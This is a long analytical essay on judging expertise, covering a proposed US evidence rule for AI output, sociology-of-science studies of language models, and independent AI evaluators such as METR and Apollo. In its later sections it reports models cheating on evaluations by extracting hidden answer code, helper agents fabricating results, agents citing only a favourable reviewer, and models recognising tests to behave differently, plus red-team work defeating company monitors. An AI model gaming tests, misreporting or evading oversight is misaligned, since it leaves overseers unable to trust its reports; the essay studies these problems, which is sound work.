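Specialist courts make the proposal more realistic. Since the late 1980s, American claims for vaccine injuries have gone to special masters, court officers who hear little else. Around 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and in 2009 and 2010 the special masters rejected the test cases after hearing many experts. Special masters who decide such cases year after year will learn the vocabulary and recognise arguments that have failed before. But they learn from witnesses paid by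 one side or the other, so they may become fluent in the language of expert witnesses rather than that of immunologists.

Judges also learn less from experience when they never find out whether their rulings were right. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts proposals for the rules committee, has argued that judges should screen suspected fake recordings because they are "repeat players" who will get better at it, while jurors see only one case. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, doubted that judges would do better with fakes so hard to detect. Capra's argument holds only if judges later find out which recordings were fake, and usually they will not.

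Cheng, who had found little difference between Frye and Daubert, has since proposed abandoning general tests of method. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022) he argued that neither judges nor juries are competent to answer scientific questions, and that the law should instead ask them what the relevant scientists believe. A jury would decide whether experts think a vaccine causes autism, rather than whether it does. The survey of state judges supports him, because it suggests that judges understand general acceptance better than testing or error rates. The best argument against him is the case of the hair examiners, who agreed with one another but were wrong about how much a hair could prove. Cheng's rule would work there only if judges could tell that the relevant experts were statisticians and research scientists, who had good reason to doubt the examiners.

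### Proposed Rule 707

All these rules assume that the expert is a person. Rule 702 also covers an expert who uses an AI system to reach her opinion, since the judge can ask her how it works. But a witness with no expertise may report what a system produced. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) includes an abstract in which law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

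To close this gap, the rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. If one side offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, and the same statement from a human would count as expert testimony, the judge would have to apply Rule 702's reliability requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments. Bellin would instead use the rule against hearsay, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside court. The committee thought that rule was unlikely to apply, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

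The committee held two public hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the draft unchanged, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, the phrase covers a computer printout. According to *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026), the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative future need. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already receiving such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

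A more basic objection came from a witness at one of the hearings, who told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that judges should not have to translate a vocabulary designed for human experts into terms that fit algorithms. The committee worried that separate standards would complicate cases in which an expert relies on AI, because the judge would have to apply one set to the system and another to the expert. The witness's objection still has some force. For an expert, "reliable application" of a method means following it properly in the case at hand. A language model may follow no method that anyone can state, so the judge would have to decide what the phrase means before applying it.

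In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules rewrote the proposal and published the new text with a long explanatory note. The new version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It repeats the requirements of Rule 702 in full and requires a party to give fair notice before using AI evidence. Ordinarily that party must also provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

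The note lists what a judge would usually consider. He could use documents to find out whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the other side has had access to it, and what records it keeps. Other points require an understanding of the system, such as whether its training data represent the people in the case and whether the circumstances of its validation were similar enough to those of the case. Suppose a face recognition system has a low error rate on passport photographs, and the police used it on a blurred image from a shop camera. A judge will see that these differ, but he is less likely to know whether a change of camera angle or a software update matters as much.

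Under the note, judges should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but an expert can overcome the problem by describing how developers trained the system and showing through validation studies that it is seldom wrong. That comes close to Goldman's advice to go by track record. It would let judges assess systems they could never understand, provided that someone has checked enough of the answers. Researchers can check a system that compares faces or DNA samples by testing it on cases where they already know the answer. It is much harder to check answers to the official's question of whether a model is safe.

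The redraft would also return the judge to a familiar task, because he would usually be screening a human expert who vouches for the machine. That expert may well work for the company that built it, since few other people know enough about how it works.

The committee did not publish the new version for comment and decided to hear first from specialists in AI and law. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), panellists at the committee's Boston meeting on 15 October 2026 struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Without that distinction, a judge can't know when the rule applies. Overley reported on 3 November, in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

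Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the rule would take years to come into force. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said in May that a related rule on faked recordings could not take effect before December 2028 if the committee published it that summer, which it did not. On the same timetable, a version of Rule 707 published in the summer of 2027 could take effect no earlier than December 2029. Until then, if a police officer offers to tell a jury what a chatbot concluded, the judge will have to decide whether and how to apply rules written for human witnesses.

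## Whether an expert must belong to a community

Draft Rule 707 would sometimes have let judges admit an AI system's conclusion because the system was seldom wrong. Goldman's definition of an expert supports that approach, because it requires many true beliefs and the skill to apply them but does not require having colleagues. Collins, by contrast, holds that people become experts by joining a group and absorbing what its members know. Orchard and Lodoen, following Collins and Evans, add that becoming an expert takes recognition from others as well as individual accomplishment.

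Most human experts meet both definitions. The patient's surgeon knows far more than most people about backs, and she learned this among other surgeons. An astrologer who has spent forty years among astrologers meets Collins's definition but not Goldman's, because few of her beliefs about the influence of the stars are true. An AI system that answers medical questions more accurately than most doctors meets Goldman's definition, if it can have beliefs at all, but it belongs to no community of doctors.

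Goldman's definition leaves the judge to find out who has the true beliefs, and a community helps him do that. The surgeon's colleagues have seen her operate and can vouch for her. They share standards, so they will notice if she recommends an operation that most surgeons gave up years ago. Her reputation among them also gives her a reason to be careful about what she claims. A community can still be wrong, as the FBI's hair examiners were.

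### How physicists rejected a fringe paper

Collins (2014), in *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, compared what experts and non-experts can draw on when they judge a claim from outside the scientific consensus. Late in 2010, a physicist whom he calls John Clapham sent him a paper. Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, and a physics journal had published his work. He argued that LIGO and similar detectors, part of a billion-dollar international programme, could never work. The detectors send their light through a vacuum, and Clapham claimed that a gravitational wave would show up only if the light passed through a material.

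In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, a 2011 working paper on the case, Collins describes emailing Clapham's paper to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists and asking them to treat it as if a colleague had passed it on. Ten replied, and none meant to study it further. Two had heard of the journal and one had heard of the author, although Clapham had posted more than fifty papers on the preprint server that physicists use. One physicist in the field called the paper professionally done, with clear figures and mostly explained equations.

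Collins identified eight reasons to ignore the paper, based on the replies and his own knowledge of the field. He then asked which of these reasons an outsider could use.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | What an outsider would need in order to use it |
|---|---|
| Training directs physicists to some journals and authors and away from others | The same training |
| The style is subtly wrong | A sense of how physicists normally write |
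| They had never heard of the journal | Knowledge of which journals a physicist would have heard of |
| They had never heard of the author | Knowledge of which authors a physicist would have heard of |
| They had never come across this article or a similar one by him | Knowledge of what physicists normally come across |
| The author has accomplished little in science | A standard of accomplishment |
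| The journal and the paper keep citing the same few people | A sense of how much is too much |
| Physicists stopped taking attacks on relativity seriously long ago | Knowledge of which debates are over |

Several of these look like the outward signs that Goldman recommends to novices, but a reader can learn little from them without a standard of comparison. Collins had never heard of the journal or the author either, and he did not know whether he should have. After decades among the physicists, he could use only the last of these grounds. One of the physicists pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. A very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw no obvious warning signs.

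Only one of the ten said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds. Others admitted the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Collins argues that funders should not change the programme in response to the paper, even if it turns out to be right one day, because the specialists did not think it worth their time. That is sensible advice for a funder. The study shows how a community decides what to ignore, but it does not measure how often the community ignores something good.

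### What language models miss

Collins and Thorne use the eight grounds to argue that language models should do well on settled questions and badly where specialists are still sorting good ideas from bad. Physicists learn nearly all of the grounds by talking in small, closed groups, where new ideas circulate before anyone writes much about them. A language model learns from text and takes no part in those conversations. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, which is a settled question, every model said no, as medical researchers do.

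The argument is weak where it infers that this cannot be learned from text because physicists learn it by talking. Clapham's isolation left written traces, such as who cites whom and which part of the preprint server his papers ended up in. A model that had read most of physics might use these traces to place his paper on the fringe. Collins and Thorne concede that it might stumble on similar criteria this way, but object that such statistics would rule out every innovation, because a new idea has hardly any presence in the literature. Yet a physicist who ignores authors he has never heard of rules out newcomers too. If the physicists do better, it is because they know when to make an exception. They made two exceptions for Joseph Weber, whose unorthodox claims they examined before rejecting them.

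Better evidence comes from a trick question. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) told a panel of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two models noticed that no neutron star can be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected the merger, because the waves from such a heavy system have too low a frequency. Collins devised the question, so he had picked up something among the physicists that the models had not learned from print. But the wording may have counted against the models, since a model told to write a paper may leave out an objection that it would have raised if asked whether the discovery was possible.

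### A chatbot that relied on fringe papers

Collins and Thorne also worked with Paul Newbury and two physicists at Cardiff, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, to study what happens when a chatbot relies on physics papers from outside the mainstream. They set up two versions of a commercial chatbot to draw on small collections of these papers, without retraining the underlying model. One version dealt with gravitational waves and the other with the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but that no accepted theory predicts. The team put eleven questions to these versions and to the standard chatbot, and the physicists marked each full answer out of ten for correctness. The table gives both physicists' marks for five of the questions.

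| Question | Standard chatbot | Version relying on fringe papers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine-structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Can the constant be derived from the best way of packing objects together? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| Has LIGO detected gravitational waves? | 8 and 7 | 2 and 2 |
| Are there other ways to detect them? | 8 and 10 | 2 and 1 |

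The standard chatbot scored at least 6 on all eleven questions. A layperson would have had little basis for telling it apart from the fringe version, because both wrote fluently and at length. Both said that LIGO had detected gravitational waves, but the fringe version described the waves as disturbances of the vacuum and not of spacetime, and a reader has to know some physics to recognize this mistake. The fringe version also named ten published explanations for the origin of the fine-structure constant and presented them as a consensus. This would have reassured a novice who followed the advice to count experts, though a more careful novice might have wondered why there were ten different explanations for a single number.

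The chatbot also removed signs that readers of the original papers could have checked. Someone who finds Clapham's article can at least look up the journal, as some of Collins's physicists did, but a person who gets the same idea from a chatbot may never learn where it came from.

Collins and colleagues write that the non-physicists on the team could not have told the answers apart without the physicists' help. They did not test this, and it is hard to believe of Collins on gravitational waves. No laypeople took part, so the experiment does not show how many of them the fringe version would fool. The two physicists who marked the answers also chose the fringe papers and the questions, but the gap in marks is too wide for that to explain much of it.

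### Authority without membership

Some philosophers think that an AI system can deserve deference without belonging to any community. Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", a phrase Rico Hauswald has also used as a paper title, because they have proved reliable and know more than the people who consult them. Lange considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with such a system's output. He finds that the usual objections to this, such as the danger of deferring uncritically, are stronger for AI, because users cannot see how a system reaches its answers and its authority tends to reinforce itself. He prefers to treat the output as one part of a user's total evidence. On that view, a user may count a system's lack of a community as a reason for caution, but it does not disqualify the system.

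Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the knower, and conclude that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's institute of biomedical ethics, they allow such systems only a weak authority in certain contexts. But they think that a person who uses an AI system successfully can form a hybrid agent with it, and that the hybrid can be both expert and authority. The hybrid is still connected to a community through the person in it. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with the help of a model still answers to other radiologists.

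### Improvement and the written record

Lange's argument depends on reliability, and models have become more reliable very quickly. Collins and Thorne think this progress is partly an illusion, because the improvement is in the written record that people produce and models absorb.

Collins and Thorne illustrate this with the Monty Hall problem. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the others. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three. In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version in which the doors were made of glass. It still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. ChatGPT later got the puzzle right. Collins and Thorne presume that by then people had discussed Fraser's version online or developers had added a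 correction.

To test their explanation, Collins and Thorne needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models about a Monty Hall game played by the few survivors of an apocalypse, and all 20 advised switching. They also asked people, and excluded four of the fourteen replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the original solution. The other ten respondents all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with the door they first chose, because it hides a goat two times in three.

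The question did not say what the contestant wanted, though, and switching is the right advice for someone who wants the car. Two of the ten people also thought the odds were even, a mistake the models avoided. Another trial is awkward for Collins and Thorne. After ChatGPT had learned to handle glass doors, Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT answered perfectly, although Collins had only just made the puzzle up. Collins and Thorne call this a puzzle in itself. They also predict that models will solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of its publication, because it will then be part of the written record. A model that had become better at reasoning would solve it too, so a success would not show which explanation is right.

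Collins and Thorne's cautious claim is that some sudden improvements in models, especially on particular puzzles, come from changes in the record. They accept that better designs, larger models and better training also help. Their bolder claim is that models seem cleverer only because humans are getting cleverer, and that models fail as soon as a question is new.

Mathematics is the hardest test for the bold form. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved, the proof cannot have come from the written record, though the methods may have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists related results. One is AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which a language model proposes algorithms, an automatic test scores them and the search continues from the results. Its developers reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. In other cases, AI agents,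 which carry out long tasks with little supervision, beat human experts at tuning the training of small language models. These systems improved by trying things and measuring the results, so they added to what people had written.

Collins and Thorne can reply that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal science. This is research whose practitioners agree so fully on assumptions and procedures that progress means solving set puzzles, which takes time and resources but not creativity. Their example is molecular biology. Mathematics fits only in part, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof but often need a new idea to prove a hard theorem. Collins and Thorne would also have to say in advance which fields are hypernormal, because if they called a field hypernormal whenever a machine succeeded in it, no result could count against them.

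The claim that an expert must belong to a community is therefore wrong as it stands, but a narrower version holds. Models can go beyond the written record where something other than a specialist's opinion shows whether they have succeeded, such as a machine-checked proof or a measured speed. But mathematicians still have to judge whether a new theorem is interesting, and much of science depends on similar judgments by specialists.

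### Research papers by AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work of this second kind, where no automatic check exists. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference referees would, on a scale from 1 to 6.

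The papers got a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. The graders found that the agents' first ideas resembled the researchers' own early ones, but the agents dropped the ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

Collins would expect something like this. On his account, the agents had the literature but not the judgment researchers learn from one another about when the evidence is strong enough to abandon an idea. But the results fit other explanations equally well. The agents lost track of their instructions during the long runs and left more than half of their budgets for model use unspent. The researchers who ran the study disagree about whether the underlying fault was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to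 get stuck on an early conclusion.

The evidence is also thin. There were only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A second run on one of the questions, with a model from a different company, gave much the same result, but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

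The writing agents also collected reviews from other AI systems, which served as substitute colleagues. One reviewer was an agent told to read the finished paper as a qualified referee would. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that human graders later found. But it listed fatal faults among minor ones, and it usually gave a "weak reject" to papers the humans rejected outright. The writing agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited it in their final reports, although the other reviewers were far less favourable. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

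Human referees are inconsistent too. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A scientific community's verdict on a single paper is therefore noisy, but the community has the strength that other researchers later try to use the result.

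### Copies, rivals and other stand-ins

Many copies of one model can do some of the work of colleagues. In experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Such checking is useful when the evidence is at hand and a copy only has to look at it, but much less useful against a mistake that all the copies share.

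Rival models are not always much better. The 20 models that gave the same answer to the apocalypse puzzle came from about ten companies. The reviewing tools in the NeurIPS experiments did disagree, which is more promising, but the agents responded by emphasising the reviewer they preferred, and there was no community of authors to criticise them for it.

A group of models could come closer to a community in Collins's sense if its members had a history together. Each would need a lasting record of which others had made claims that failed, and a poor record would need to have consequences, such as being ignored. Engineers could build such a group, but an outsider would then face the same difficulty he has with astrologers, since a group can carefully track its members' records by a standard that has nothing to do with the truth. Collins and Thorne have a different worry about letting models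 learn from unlimited conversation. Scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and without similar boundaries nobody could correct what the models picked up.

The more practical substitute is a human community that forms around a system. Doctors trust a thermometer, which belongs to no community, because people calibrate it and would notice if it went wrong. Hospitals that compared a model's advice with what happened to their patients could similarly vouch for the model, and they would have their own reputations to protect. This helps the patient more than the official, who has no comparable results to go by.

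### How to settle the question

Researchers could test whether private discussion gives specialists something that models lack. They would collect new papers in one field of physics, including fringe papers and odd ideas that might succeed, before anyone had responded in print. Specialists, physicists from neighbouring fields and models would predict which papers the field would still take seriously in five years. Some of the models would also receive recordings of the specialists' private discussions. If the recordings made no difference and the models did as well as the specialists, Collins and Thorne would be wrong about the importance of discussion. If only the models with recordings did as well, Collins and Thorne would be right about its importance, but wrong if they thought that a machine could not learn from it.

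The test would need many papers. If one odd idea in fifty succeeds, a thousand papers would contain only about twenty successes, and the test needs those to show whether a judge can recognise an unknown Einstein. Specialists would also have to let strangers record conversations they usually keep private. And the specialists' opinion in five years is only a substitute for the truth, so the researchers should prefer fields where an experiment will have given an answer by then.

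Two smaller tests would be easier. Collins and Thorne could write a new puzzle every few months, keep it off the internet, and give it once to each new generation of models. If scores rose on puzzles nobody had discussed, that would count against the claim that only the record improves. Kirgis and colleagues could give their AI reviewers a mix of good and bad human-written papers, with author and journal names removed, and see whether they accept the good ones. Until someone does this, an official who hears that AI reviewers have rejected a safety report cannot tell whether they would have rejected any report.

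## Independent evaluators of AI systems

The official could turn from AI reviewers to people who test AI models for a living. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Neither builds the models it tests, and both depend on companies for much of the information they use. People disagree about whether such evaluators can still learn enough for the public to rely on them.

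### How evaluators test a model

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which compares a model with people by the length of the tasks it can finish.

Evaluators first get access to the model, usually through an API, a connection that lets their software send it instructions. In June 2026 OpenAI also gave METR (2026) a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and answers to a questionnaire. Access can be brief, as in September, when METR (2026) had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

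The evaluators then choose tasks, mostly software and research problems in METR's case. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks that would take a person at least eight hours. The model works on each task inside a harness, software that lets it run commands and keep track of what it has done. METR runs a model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. OpenAI points out that the harness affects how well a model uses tools and recovers from mistakes, so a low score may be due to the harness.

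METR also has to know how hard the tasks are for people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the log-odds of success are zero, so the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. If a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks, the curve puts its time horizon at four hours, halfway between one and sixteen on a logarithmic scale. The model then has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

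Evaluators also read transcripts, the records of what the model did, to find out how it succeeded or failed. They then write a report, which the company may see first. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the Opus 5.5 test, though METR approved the final text. The summary covered whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR did not try to check whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety policy, or whether the model behaved as its developers intended.

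The human times are a weak point. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting errors in them might cut the best models' time horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out no change or a cut of 60 percent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, even by accident. One reader replied that the long-term trend doesn't depend on those few tasks, which is a fair defence of the trend but less useful to an official who has to decide about one model.

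A time horizon measured on one kind of work is also a poor guide to performance on other kinds. In January, METR (2026) noted that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to use a computer by looking at the screen.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. Testers can count the steps it completes, and no real network is put at risk. A range is closer to a real attack than a quiz about hacking is, but a model that takes over a simulated network might still fail against a company whose security staff notice the intrusion and respond. A model that fails on the range may succeed later with a better harness or more attempts.

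### Eleven hours or 270

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
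|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The right way to count cheating depends on what one wants to know. Counting it as failure shows how often the model does the task properly, but may understate its ability, because the model might have succeeded without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives a model that finds the answer the same credit as one that works it out. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The firearms examiners' error rate similarly depended on how statisticians counted inconclusive answers.

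METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and two of the figures are far above that.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended more on evidence from OpenAI than on METR's own measurement. METR said so, and added that OpenAI could have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

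METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check such work, so the result depends on the judgment of the people who mark it. METR's staff are well placed to judge evaluations because designing them is their job.

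### What evaluators know

Evaluators design and run tests themselves, so they have contributory expertise in testing. Some can also train small models, but few people outside the largest companies have trained a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. Most evaluators probably know about that kind of training from papers and from talking with the people who do it, which gives the best of them interactional expertise. The security engineers and biologists who join them bring referred expertise.

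| Part of a developer's claim | Expertise needed to judge it |
|---|---|
| The model completes these tasks this often | Contributory, in testing |
| The tests brought out everything the model can do | Contributory in testing, and at least interactional in model building |
| The model would give an attacker or poisoner little help | Contributory in security or biology, and interactional in testing |
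| Training did not reward deception | Contributory in model building, or close to it, and the company's records |
| The company's monitors would catch misbehaviour | Contributory in testing, and access to the monitors |

Evaluators are most effective when they can attack a system. METR has published two such exercises this year. In March, one of its employees described spending three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both times, they found new vulnerabilities. Someone who has never built a monitor can still show that one has a vulnerability. Finding none would have been weaker evidence, because another team might have found some.

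Evaluators are less able to judge claims about training, because they have to rely on what the company tells them. To review one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a report, as well as the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. A well-informed questioner can learn a good deal this way, as Collins did from Barish. But Collins knew what to ask about LIGO's noise largely because another insider had already raised the doubt.

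### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. METR observed substantial evaluation awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showing that this awareness affects how models behave.

Human experts seldom behave as differently under evaluation as an AI model could. A surgeon may take more care while an examiner watches, but she can't greatly change how she operates, and her colleagues also see her on ordinary days. A model could behave well in nearly every test and differently in actual use.

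Suppose a model misbehaves in one percent of ordinary tasks. If evaluators ran 1,000 tests that it could not tell from ordinary work, they would expect to see about ten cases of misbehaviour, and would almost certainly see at least one. If the model recognised 95 percent of the tests and behaved well in those, they would expect an average of half a case, and would have about a 61 percent chance of seeing none.

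Running more tests of the same sort would help evaluators only a little. They would learn more by making the tests more like ordinary work, reading the model's reasoning, or studying records of what it did outside of tests. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, because such training might teach a model to hide its intentions.

METR also found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one way. If OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it could probably detect something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. But by this reasoning, a better-behaved model would be harder to interpret. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release could not show whether they had, because that would take deep access to the company's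 internal systems.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for having them. First, companies use models internally, often long before release, so some of the worst risks may arise before outsiders see anything. Second, many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Third, models can show evaluation awareness, which means they recognize that they are being tested. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

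In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with talks over the details, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

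Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Anthropic gives other evaluators two lower levels of access, and those on the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

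OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce had set out its terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
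| What they see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | No company approval, limited redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI may restrict the evidence | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models fits poorly with Apollo's argument, since risk during internal use is one of the main reasons to embed evaluators. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will see them.

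METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

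### Immersion and independence

If Collins is right about how people learn to judge, embedded evaluators may benefit most from talking with engineers. Engineers are likely to know which results their colleagues doubt and which safeguards nobody relies on, and little of this reaches a safety report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees show outside researchers what they are missing (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

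Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive talk with anyone else. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Von Arx complains that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

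Evaluators also have little time. Collins had spent nearly ten years among physicists when he passed for one. Evaluators have a head start because they already know much of the technical language. Even so, in six weeks they can probably learn where the records are but not which ones the engineers trust.

Longer stays have their own drawbacks. Evaluators who spend two years among a company's engineers may come to agree with them about which doubts are worth raising, and may hesitate to embarrass people they like. They also need the company's goodwill to stay. Reuters reports that the parties have discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also keep evaluators from comparing companies and noticing when one has unusual habits.

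Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially, but the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, Accenture, is one of its business partners. Financial rules also don't prevent evaluators from befriending the company's staff or coming to share their point of view. It might help if half of each team left after a year and people who had never worked inside the company reviewed the team's conclusions.

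### What deeper access has found

A study METR published in November gives some idea of what evaluators can learn with deep access to an AI company. Its staff had several months of such access to Anthropic to study how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

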